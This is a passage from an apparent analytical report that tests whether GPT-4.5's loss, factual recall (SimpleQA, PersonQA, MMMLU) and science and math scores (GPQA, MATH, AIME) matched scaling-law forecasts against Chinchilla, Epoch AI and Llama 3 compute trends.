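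OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4's results on the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI graphed, closely matched the forecast. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

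The method can't forecast a skill that small models lack entirely, because OpenAI could only use problems that every small model solved at least once. Trends among small models can also mislead. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, bigger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict" and that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, but it published none for GPT-4.5.

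"High accuracy" is also too vague without a number, because at this scale a small error in total loss is equivalent to a large difference in compute. The original Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of 1.784 for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. If the model's loss were 1% higher, at 1.802, it would be no better than the fit predicts for three times GPT-4's compute. A miss of that size would be hard to see on a graph that covers four or more orders of magnitude.

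### Chen's claim on release day

In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Chen whether the returns from adding similar amounts of compute and data had begun to tail off at GPT-4.5's size. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen answered. He said OpenAI projects performance from all the models it has trained before and called GPT-4.5 "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude."

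"The same returns" is compatible with smaller gains. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the amount removed keeps shrinking. On the Chinchilla fit, the last tenfold increase before GPT-4 lowers the loss by 0.055, and the next one lowers it by 0.038. A model can therefore fall exactly on the curve even though the latest tenfold increase lowered the loss by about 30% less than the one before. Chen probably meant that gains still followed the predicted curve, since he went on to talk about projections.

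Bob McGrew, Chen's predecessor, gave a similar account after leaving OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes him as saying that pretraining "isn't dead" and is waiting for reasoning to catch up to "log-linear returns", meaning that each gain of the same size takes ten times the compute. McGrew also thought pretraining was no longer the best use of compute in 2025, because o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. He isn't fully independent, since OpenAI credits him as one of the executives behind GPT-4.5.

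Chen counted efficiency gains along with compute, but he didn't specify whether the tenfold increase included those gains or whether they came on top of a tenfold increase in raw compute. Under the Chinchilla fit, a tenfold total increase should remove 30% of the reducible loss, while the rough 150-fold total estimated earlier should remove 54%. Chen's statement that the model met its projection is consistent with either figure.

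Chen also cited the model's name as support, telling Kantrowitz that the result "aligns with what 4.5 would be". But two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI originally intended the model to be GPT-5 and that it never showed the across-the-board jump needed for that name. If OpenAI chose the name after seeing the results, the match between them is not evidence that OpenAI forecast the results correctly.

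Chen gave no figure for "the same returns", and he slightly exaggerated the figures he did give. He said that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o 60% of the time for everyday use and "almost" 70% of the time for knowledge work. OpenAI's launch post from the same day gave win rates between 56.8% and 63.2%.

### The April 2025 discussion

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation about the training run. Sam Altman, the chief executive, talked with Tootoonchian, the system architect; Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining; and Daniel Selsam, who researches data efficiency. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which consists of machine-generated notes with quotations, the project began about two years before the launch and aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Behind GPT-4.5* that the team met the target.

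"Ten times smarter" has no obvious unit. The version a laboratory could check is effective compute, measured by running the loss curve backwards. Take the new model's loss L, find the point on GPT-4's curve that has the same loss, and read off the compute:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

If GPT-4.5's result were ten times GPT-4's, the team could fairly say it had met its forecast. But ten times the raw compute should have been enough for that without better methods, and OpenAI had nearly two years of better methods to add. A total of only ten would mean that those methods helped little, that a shortage of data cancelled their benefit, or that the raw increase was smaller than most people think. OpenAI has not published a value, so there's no way to tell whether the total was only ten.

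The team worked hard to make its forecasts hold and started preparing about a year before the run. According to Hamamoto, it began with GPT-4's configuration, added changes one at a time, and checked that each still helped as the models got bigger, because gains in small experiments often disappear or reverse at scale. One speaker quoted by Deciphr AI was surprised by how differently parts of the work scaled. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarizes later reporting by the news site The Information, says a central problem with the model was that pretraining changes that worked on smaller models did not carry over well to larger ones.

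OpenAI also kept changing the training recipe during the run. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker who said some of those changes had "a quite good impact", better than the team anticipated. Chen described stopping, diagnosing and restarting runs as normal practice for all of OpenAI's foundation models, including GPT-4. If the final loss matched the prediction, that was therefore partly because engineers adjusted the run to reach it. OpenAI fixed its prediction for GPT-4 near the start of the run, but Chen didn't tell Kantrowitz when it fixed the one for GPT-4.5.

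A model can get a low loss on public text by memorizing it, so a change that only improves memorization can look like an increase in intelligence. To avoid this, the speakers said, OpenAI prefers to measure loss on its own code repository, which is not on the internet. This guards well against memorization, but the repository covers only one company's source code. Loss on it could fall as predicted while knowledge of medicine or history improved faster or slower. A speaker quoted by Deciphr AI acknowledged that findings about scaling are "very dependent on the metric that you choose."

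The team also made the much broader claim that lower loss makes a model more intelligent in ways that are hard to pin down, such as common sense and a feel for context. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker on "incredibly nuanced abilities that were not in anyone's bingo card." Users may well have noticed such abilities, but abilities that nobody predicted can't count as a successful forecast. If anything, the remark suggests that OpenAI could forecast the loss but not what the lower loss would do for users.

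Altman said that compute no longer held back OpenAI's best models, a remark that gave Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* its headline. The team's new bottleneck was data. Small runs have all the text they need, so a forecast based on them holds only if the supply of text keeps growing along with compute. A large run that goes short should finish with a higher loss than forecast. Chen's "same returns" can still be true if the shortage was mild at this size or if better methods made up for it. According to Hamamoto, Selsam expected further progress to come from algorithms that use more compute to learn more from the same text.

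Windows Central also quotes Paino calling GPT-4o "a GPT-4-caliber model", which he said OpenAI had retrained using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research program. This supports the earlier case for using GPT-4o as the baseline when isolating the effect of scale. It also means that some of GPT-4o's gains came from the GPT-4.5 program.

### The reports about Orion

Other people at OpenAI had given a gloomier account while the model was still unfinished and known internally as Orion. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly, in a story that Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes at length. Altman had told staff in May, while the model was training, that Orion would likely be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who had since used it said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten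 GPT-3. Some researchers thought it wasn't reliably better at certain tasks, and one employee named coding as a possible example.

The comparison with GPT-3 spread most widely, but it proves little, because a tenfold increase in compute should improve a model less than a seventyfold increase.

Bloomberg's report a few days later is harder to dismiss. In the version NDTV carried, two people familiar with the matter said that Orion had missed OpenAI's "desired performance" and that the company did not consider it as big a step over its existing models as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 was halfway between GPT-3 and GPT-4, this compares two half-generation steps, and Orion's was the smaller one by this account.

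However, OpenAI's "existing models" by then included GPT-4o, so Orion was being compared with a stronger baseline than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had finished the first round of training only in September and was still post-training the model. Two of the sources attributed part of the coding problem to a lack of coding data, which agrees with what the team said about data the following April.

OpenAI's own preference tests give Bloomberg's sources some support. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI found that human raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. GPT-4.5's win rates over GPT-4o correspond to odds between 1.3 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, that is between a third and two-thirds of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5. This is only a rough check, because the prompts differed and GPT-4o is harder to beat than the original GPT-4.

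None of these reports directly contradicts Chen. No source in either story claimed that the loss was worse than projected, and the "desired performance" may have been well above what the scaling curve predicted. Staff hoping for GPT-5 would have been disappointed by a model that improved exactly as much as a tenfold increase in compute predicts. The coding results are more awkward for OpenAI, because its favorite measure is loss on its own code, while Orion was reportedly weak at answering coding questions it hadn't trained on. If both accounts are right, the model's ability to predict code improved as much as forecast, but its ability to solve new problems improved less than the company wanted.

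Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Chen was promoting a new product, and Altman had answered the 2024 reports with "There is no wall", as Platformer noted. The anonymous sources may have seen only an early version. GPT-4.5's loss was probably close to OpenAI's forecast. The company had already extended a curve across four orders of magnitude for GPT-4, and this time it needed to extend it by only one more, though with less spare data. This is decent evidence that the scaling law for loss still held, but very weak evidence about useful gains. Within months, OpenAI was putting its effort into post-training, where Epoch AI thinks extra compute brought more improvement.

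## Factual knowledge: SimpleQA, PersonQA and multilingual MMLU

If GPT-4.5's loss fell as OpenAI forecast, the benefit should be easiest to find in how many facts the model knows. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it must have learned in training what year a provincial museum opened. OpenAI's published results show large gains over GPT-4o on two knowledge tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA, and a small gain on a third, MMMLU, which is a translated version of the older MMLU exam.

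### Why larger models know more

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models stored roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a company's founding year, if 500 years are plausible, takes about nine bits. At two bits per parameter, GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters could hold 400 billion facts of that size, so it isn't obvious why such a model would run out of room for facts.

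Part of the answer is that much of a network does other work, such as grammar and reasoning. Repetition matters too, because models are bad at recalling facts that rarely appear in their training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured size and repetition together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very obscure, and checked the details of each reference against publication databases. The quality of the references followed

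$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the training text mentions it), and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation across 16 open models, and 74–94% within any one model family.

The paper's suggested explanation is that a network stores more facts than it has independent directions for, so the facts interfere with each other. Seeing a fact more often in training strengthens its signal, and adding parameters reduces the interference. A larger model should therefore gain most on facts that are slightly too rare for a smaller one to recall.

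Better training methods don't seem to help models recall many more rare facts. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models knew no more rare facts than older ones of the same size. Scores on one reasoning-heavy science test, by contrast, rose by about two points a month at a given size. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found serious faults in the first version of Li's paper, but this result held up in every check. Recall is therefore a better test of scale than most, since two years of improved methods shouldn't inflate the gain by much.

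### The three results

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 62.5% | 38.2% | 47% | 15% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 37.1% | 61.8% | 44% | 80.3% |
| PersonQA, correct | 78% | 28% | 55% | |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 19% | 52% | 20% | |
| MMMLU, correct | 85.1% | 81.5% | | 81.1% (high effort) |

SimpleQA is OpenAI's own test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second person answered every question independently, and the team dropped those where the second answer differed from the original. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

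GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both attempted nearly every question, so a greater willingness to guess can't explain the 24-point gain. Chance can't explain it either, because the sampling error on the gap is only about ±2 points with this many questions.

OpenAI's method of choosing the questions is a bigger worry. Writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, usually all versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This removed questions that those models reliably got right. GPT-4.5 was not used in the filtering, so some of its lead may be an artifact. Wei and colleagues checked for this problem by testing models from Anthropic, a rival developer, and those models struggled too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right, and 44.5% of those it attempted, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. The questions seem to be hard for models in general, so the artifact is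 probably modest.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also criticized the original SimpleQA for incorrect reference answers, lopsided topics and redundant questions, and reduced it to a cleaner set of 1,000 questions. Those faults matter less for this comparison because they affect both models' scores.

PersonQA asks questions about people that can be answered from public facts. GPT-4.5 scored 50 points higher than GPT-4o, but this gain is poor evidence about scale. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, as they appear to be, GPT-4o gave no answer to about 20% of the questions, o1 to 25% and GPT-4.5 to only 3%. Among the questions each model did answer, GPT-4o was right 35% of the time, o1 73% and GPT-4.5 80%. So o1 came close to GPT-4.5's accuracy on the questions it answered, although OpenAI had improved it mainly through post-training.

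The scores also aren't stable. Two months later, in the system card for its reasoning model o3, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 47% on PersonQA, down from 55%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed (75%), so o1 seems to have declined to answer more often in the later test. Nobody has published PersonQA scores for a series of models of different sizes, so there is no trend to compare GPT-4.5's result with.

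MMMLU, by contrast, left little room for improvement. It is a translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from school to professional level. GPT-4o already scored 81.5%, so GPT-4.5 could gain at most 18.5 points. GPT-4.5 made about a fifth fewer errors than GPT-4o on MMMLU, compared with two-fifths fewer on SimpleQA.

The ceiling only partly explains the small gain. o3-mini practically ties with GPT-4o on MMMLU, even though it gets fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions right. A model can evidently do well on MMMLU while knowing few rare facts, by using common ones and reasoning through the options, so a 3.6-point gain is very weak evidence about whether scaling worked.

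### Is there a trend to compare with?

For SimpleQA, the remaining benchmark, the best comparison would be between models of several sizes from one family, but small models answer so few questions correctly that their scores are hard to use. Even GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored only 8.6%. Li's questions work better because they range from national capitals to the founding years of obscure colleges, so they can distinguish between small models as well as large ones.

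| Models and test | Score, smallest to largest | Gain per tenfold parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B, Li's questions | 39.2% to 52.2% | 14 points |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B, Li's questions | 20.4% to 46.5% | 18 points |
| 93 open models, Li's questions | | 16 points |
| The same 93, only the three middle levels of difficulty | | 22 to 30 points |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, Smith and colleagues' references | | 22 to 24 points |

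Li's list omits Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but includes two fine-tuned versions of it, Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, which score 45.6% and 52.2%. Neither beats Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. Post-training can evidently cancel the advantage of nearly six times as many parameters, at least in test scores.

The last two rows are the fairest comparison for SimpleQA. Li's overall score includes questions that almost every model gets right or almost every model gets wrong, which makes the effect of model size look smaller. GPT-4o scored 38% on SimpleQA, which is on the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

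Those gains are per tenfold increase in *parameters*. If the amount of training text stays the same, ten times the parameters also means ten times the compute, and the expected gain is about 23 points. A developer following the Chinchilla rule would instead roughly triple both parameters and text. By Smith and colleagues' figures, tripling the parameters adds about 11 points. Tripling the text might add another 4, if every topic came up three times as often. The expected gain from tenfold compute is therefore between about 15 and 23 points, depending on how OpenAI split the compute between parameters and text.

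GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. If it used ten times GPT-4o's compute, that gain is at the top of the expected range or just above it. But the compute increase could have been anything from 4 to 21 times, which would put the expected gain anywhere from about 9 to about 30 points.

Recall depends more on parameters than on training text, so OpenAI's choices about model size could explain why the result is at the high end. Suppose GPT-4o was four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, in line with tmychow's account, and GPT-4.5 has 4 to 7 trillion parameters. GPT-4.5 would then be 9 to 31 times as large as GPT-4o, and the expected gain would be 22 to 34 points. If these rough guesses are right, GPT-4.5's gain was large for its compute but no larger than expected for its size.

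Recall also depends more on total parameters than on active ones. Li found that, among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. A developer can add experts without adding compute per token, so the number of facts a model recalls can grow faster than its training compute.

GPT-4o beats the original GPT-4 on most tests, but it scores slightly lower on Li's questions, 65.4% against 68.6%. GPT-4.5's gain in factual knowledge over the original GPT-4 may therefore be smaller than its gain over GPT-4o. SimpleQA can't show whether this is so, because its writers chose questions that versions of GPT-4 got wrong.

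### Working backwards from recall to size

If recall follows size this closely, researchers should be able to estimate a model's undisclosed size from its factual recall. Li attempted this in a paper covering 201 models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew from its API in July 2025.

The method's estimates are too unreliable to have settled much anyway. Li's first version put GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to what the paper said, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for the best closed models to around 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and said that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four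 days. The revised version gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Its formula would also put GPT-4 at about 620 billion parameters, about a third of the 1.8 trillion that Li lists for it.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on famous texts instead of obscure facts. It measures how often a model correctly predicts the next word of texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which appear many times in nearly every developer's training data. Because exposure to these texts is roughly constant, size should be the main difference between models. The resulting index explained 95% of the variation in size among 19 open models, which is good evidence for the link between size and memory. For closed models, the method gives only a lower bound on size, which is too loose to test whether a model learned as much as its compute predicts.

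### Why o1 beat GPT-4o

o1 got 47% on SimpleQA, about 9 points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI probably built it on a base model much like GPT-4o, so it is unlikely to have stored many more facts in pretraining. Something else must have raised its score.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers an explanation by distinguishing facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall when asked. The strongest models it tested had stored 95–98% of the facts but often failed to recall them directly. Rare facts were stored almost as often as popular ones but were harder to recall. Letting the models think before answering helped them recall some of these facts.

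GPT-4.5 may therefore have beaten GPT-4o partly by getting better at retrieving facts that both models had stored. Greater scale could have caused that improvement, but so could better post-training. OpenAI could also have raised the score by giving Wikipedia more weight in the training data, since about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions use it as a source.

However, thinking can't make up for a small store of facts. Wei and colleagues found that o1-mini scored 8.1%, no better than GPT-4o-mini. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking and found an average gain of only 2.3 points, though individual results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Without thinking, GPT-4.5 beat o1 by more than 15 points and was also well ahead of o3, which scored 49%.

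Even if we generously assume that better post-training helped GPT-4.5 as much as thinking helped o1, subtracting those 9 points leaves a gain of about 15, which is what a balanced tenfold increase in compute should bring. GPT-4.5's factual recall was therefore on trend and possibly above it. It would be clearly below trend only if OpenAI had used around 20 times GPT-4o's compute and put nearly all of the increase into a larger model, so it is fairly safe to conclude that it was not below trend. The case that it was above trend is much weaker, because the trend comes from different questions and much smaller models.

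## Science and mathematics: GPQA, MATH and AIME against compute trends

GPT-4.5's factual recall was on trend, but its results on science and mathematics exams are harder to judge. These exams require both knowledge and several steps of correct reasoning, and developers have found many ways to teach the latter after pretraining. One advantage over SimpleQA is that Epoch AI has published compute trends for two of these exams. Against those trends, GPT-4.5 did about as well in science as its compute predicted, or slightly better. Its mathematics score rose even more, but that is weaker evidence about scale.

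### The exams

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-choice questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Experts in the question's own field got 65%.

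Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Guessing scores 25%, and each question is worth about half a percentage point. By September 2026 the best model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking had reached 95.45%, so faulty official answers can't have lowered GPT-4.5's score much.

MATH is a collection of problems from American high-school competitions. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses the 1,324 test problems in the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. The model must write an answer instead of picking one from a list, so guessing is nearly useless.

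The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is one of the competitions that supplied problems for MATH. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Developers prefer the most recent exams because their problems are less likely to be in a model's training data.

### GPT-4.5's scores

OpenAI published GPT-4.5's GPQA and AIME 2024 scores at launch. Epoch AI has run GPQA Diamond itself on GPT-4.5 and many other models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

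| Model | GPQA, OpenAI's figures | GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's runs | AIME 2024, OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | | 31% | |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 48–49% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | 69% | 36.7% |
| o3-mini | 79.7% (high effort) | up to 77% | 87.3% (high effort) |

Epoch AI averages 16 runs through the GPQA questions for most models. Its prompt contains no worked examples and tells the model to think step by step. With a prompt like this, GPT-4.5 can write some working in its answer even though it isn't a reasoning model.

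The table uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because Epoch AI couldn't get scores for the original March release. If OpenAI improved the model between March and June, the full gain since March is slightly larger than the table shows.

OpenAI's figures are 2 to 5 points higher than Epoch AI's, which isn't unusual. Epoch AI compared its GPQA results with developers' own for eight leading models and found no significant differences, given a standard error of two or three points. GPT-4.5 wasn't one of the eight, but its gap is about that size. Some gaps are wider, as with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 65% according to Anthropic but averaged 55% in Epoch AI's runs. It is therefore safest to subtract scores only within a column. Subtracting Epoch AI's score for GPT-4o from OpenAI's score for GPT-4.5 would inflate the gain by two points or more.

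GPT-4's score is the least certain. It scored 31% in two sets of Epoch AI results and 33% in the set used for Epoch AI's compute trend, while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* cites 39% from the time of GPQA's release. Part of the difference may be due to formatting, because Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. A few weak models scored below 25% for this reason.

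### Epoch AI's compute trend

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted Epoch AI's benchmark results against estimated training compute. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models score little better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, each tenfold rise in compute goes with about 12 more points. On MATH Level 5, a tenfold rise goes with about 17 more points, but with much more scatter.

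Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o requires a compute figure for each. The midpoint of the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 is 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. The expected gain on GPQA is therefore between

$$12 \times \log_{10}\frac{2.6 \times 10^{26}}{5 \times 10^{25}} \approx 9 \quad\text{and}\quad 12 \times \log_{10}\frac{2.6 \times 10^{26}}{10^{25}} \approx 17$$

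points. The observed gain was 17.8 points on OpenAI's figures and 20 or 21 on Epoch AI's. Using exactly ten times GPT-4's compute for GPT-4.5 would lower both ends of the expected range by about a point. Allowing for the full range of hardware estimates would stretch it to between 5 and 21.

GPT-4.5 looks slightly better than a straight-line trend predicts, but a straight line probably underestimates the expected gain here. Denain fitted the trend mostly to models that scored between 25% and 60%. GPT-4.5 scored about 70%, up from about 50% for GPT-4o, and scores on a four-choice test follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in that range. Under the conversion ℓ from the start of this report, 12 points at a score of 45% equals about 0.82 units. Raising GPT-4o's score by 0.82 units for each tenfold increase in compute gives an expected gain of 10 to 21 points. GPT-4.5's gain is near the top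 of that range but not clearly above it.

The standard error on the difference between two of Epoch AI's scores is at most about four points, which matters much less than the uncertainty about GPT-4o's compute. If GPT-4o used 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend. If GPT-4o used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4.5 gained about twice what the trend predicts.

In Epoch AI's runs, GPT-4.5 scored 69%, 38 points above the original GPT-4's 31%. GPT-4.5 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the midpoint estimate, and the straight-line trend predicts a gain of only 13 points from that increase.

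Most of the remaining 25 points must come from better methods. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, the rate tmychow uses, then efficiency gains and the rise in raw compute together increased effective compute about 186-fold.

| Baseline | What the comparison counts | Increase | Expected gain on GPQA | Observed gain, Epoch AI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Raw compute | 5 to 26 times | 9 to 17 points | 20 to 21 points |
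| GPT-4 | Raw compute | 12 times | 13 points | 38 points |
| GPT-4 | Raw compute and efficiency | 186 times | 27 points | 38 points |

GPT-4.5 beat the highest forecast in the table by 11 points. If each tenfold increase adds 12 points, efficiency would have had to grow more than tenfold a year to explain the whole gain. That rate is possible on a narrow set of exam questions, but it is well above what tmychow assumes for models in general.

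However, the comparison depends heavily on which published GPT-4 score is used. One is 31%, barely above guessing, where an S-shaped curve is almost flat. If effective compute rose 186-fold from there, the S-curve used for GPT-4o predicts a score of 52%. Starting from the other score, 39%, it predicts 70%. GPT-4.5 can therefore look 17 points better than expected using the first score, or exactly on trend using the second.

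Epoch AI's estimates suggest that GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, but it scored 18 points higher on GPQA. Nearly half of the 38-point gain had therefore come by May 2024, probably with little or no extra compute.

### Counting better methods twice

A more basic problem with the 27-point forecast is that it may count some of the gain from better methods twice. It treats the 12-point slope as the effect of compute alone, then adds a separate allowance for better methods. But Denain's trend compares models from different years, and larger models tend to be newer, so part of the slope may already come from better methods.

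Suppose, for illustration, that the fitted models were released half a year later for each tenfold rise in compute. If efficiency grows fourfold a year, it doubles in that time. The 12 points would then reflect a twentyfold rise in effective compute, and a tenfold rise would be worth only about 9. The forecast for GPT-4.5 would drop from 27 points over GPT-4 to 21.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* implies a GPQA slope of nearly 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, more than twice Denain's figure. It fits an S-shaped curve to compute and benchmark scores within OpenAI's GPT series. On that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA, where o1 scored about 28 points higher in Epoch AI's runs. OpenAI's later models used better methods as well as more compute, so the curve counts the gains from both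 as gains from compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress in methods distorts the fit.

The steeper slope overstates the gain to expect from extra compute because it includes improvements that compute didn't cause. It predicts that GPT-4.5 would gain between 21 and 42 points over GPT-4o, which would make the actual gain of 20 look like a failure.

The double counting can also make the estimate too low. Denain notes that recent models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same compute. Because both are fairly small, models like these raise the low-compute end of the trend and flatten the slope, so it isn't obvious whether 12 points is too high or too low.

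These problems affect the comparison with GPT-4o less, because only nine months separate the two releases. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, it would have risen about threefold in that time, adding 6 points to the forecast and making it 14 to 23 points. That probably still overstates how much OpenAI's methods improved, since OpenAI seems to have started pretraining GPT-4.5 in about the month GPT-4o came out.

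### Extending the Llama 3 trend

One way around the problem is to fit the slope to models that a single company released close together. In April 2025, tmychow did this with Meta's Llama 3 family, eight text-only models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so tmychow assumed that methods had improved relatively little in that time.

tmychow fitted benchmark performance to pretraining compute across the Llama models, extended the fit to ten times GPT-4's compute, and compared the forecast with GPT-4.5's actual performance. GPT-4.5 was "on track with, if not beating," the trend.

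Anyone can repeat a rough version of this analysis for GPQA Diamond, because Epoch AI has published scores for six of the eight models. The table below uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and assumes that models of the same size used the same compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 41% |
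| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |
| Straight-line forecast for GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, observed | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 69% |

The fitted line rises 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Denain's slope is lower, at 12 points, so newer methods don't seem to have inflated it on this benchmark. GPT-4.5 scored 4 points above the line, which agrees with tmychow's conclusion, but the gap is close to the margin of error.

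GPT-4.5 is roughly on trend even under the least favorable estimate of its compute. The tenfold ratio to GPT-4's compute is an assumption, and the hardware range runs from six to 27 times. The forecast is 61% at the low end and 71% at the high end, and GPT-4.5 falls 2 points short of the higher figure.

Extrapolation is a more serious concern, since GPT-4.5 used 5.5 times the compute of the largest Llama. The Llama scores already seem to level off. The three 70B models average 18 points more than the 8B models, a rate of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the rate from 70B to 405B is only 10 points. Continuing from Llama 3.1 405B at that slower rate gives a forecast of 59%, which would put GPT-4.5 well above trend. Three sizes are too few to tell a real slowdown from noise. If the slowdown is real, the straight-line forecast is too high, which would make the test too strict for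 GPT-4.5.

Methods improved during those eight months, contrary to tmychow's assumption. Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3 70B by 6 points with the same number of parameters, which by Denain's slope is equivalent to about three times the compute. Mathematics scores rose far more, and sooner. Between April and July 2024, Meta's 70B model went from 22% to 39% on MATH Level 5, and its 8B model went from 8% to 22%. The smallest Llamas, the 1B and 3B models, are also hard to place on a compute trend. Meta made them partly by pruning and distilling larger models, so their own training compute understates the total used to produce them.

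The remaining assumption is that a trend from Meta's models applies to OpenAI's. The two companies use different data and post-training, which can shift a model's score up or down at a given amount of compute. For example, the Llama line predicts 49% for a model with GPT-4's compute, 18 points more than GPT-4 scored. GPT-4 was a year older than the first Llama 3 model, so the gap mostly reflects improved methods.

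GPT-4o is a fairer check, because it came out in the same year as the Llamas. At 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the middle of Epoch AI's compute range for GPT-4o, the line predicts 50%, and the model scored 48% or 49%. The close match is partly luck, since the line predicts 44% and 55% at the ends of the range. Still, the comparison shows no sign that OpenAI's methods in 2024 were far ahead of Meta's on this exam, so a line fitted to Llama is a reasonable standard for a model that OpenAI built on GPT-4o.

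In a footnote, tmychow describes a second calculation that starts from GPT-4's score and adds the gain expected from the rise in effective compute, at fourfold a year. It gave very similar results. The two methods also agree on GPQA. With exactly ten times GPT-4's compute, effective compute rises about 150-fold. At the Llama slope, that adds 33 or 34 points to GPT-4's 31%, which gives 65% again. Double counting is much less of a problem here than with Denain's slope, because the Llama slope comes from models of nearly the same age.

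The agreement also gives some support to the fourfold rate, at least for this exam. GPT-4's 31% is 18 points below the 49% that the Llama line predicts, and efficiency gains would have to equal about a 15-fold increase in compute to close that gap. Llama 3 came out only 13 to 21 months after GPT-4, so the rate between those models would have been somewhat higher than fourfold a year.

### Post-training aimed at the exams

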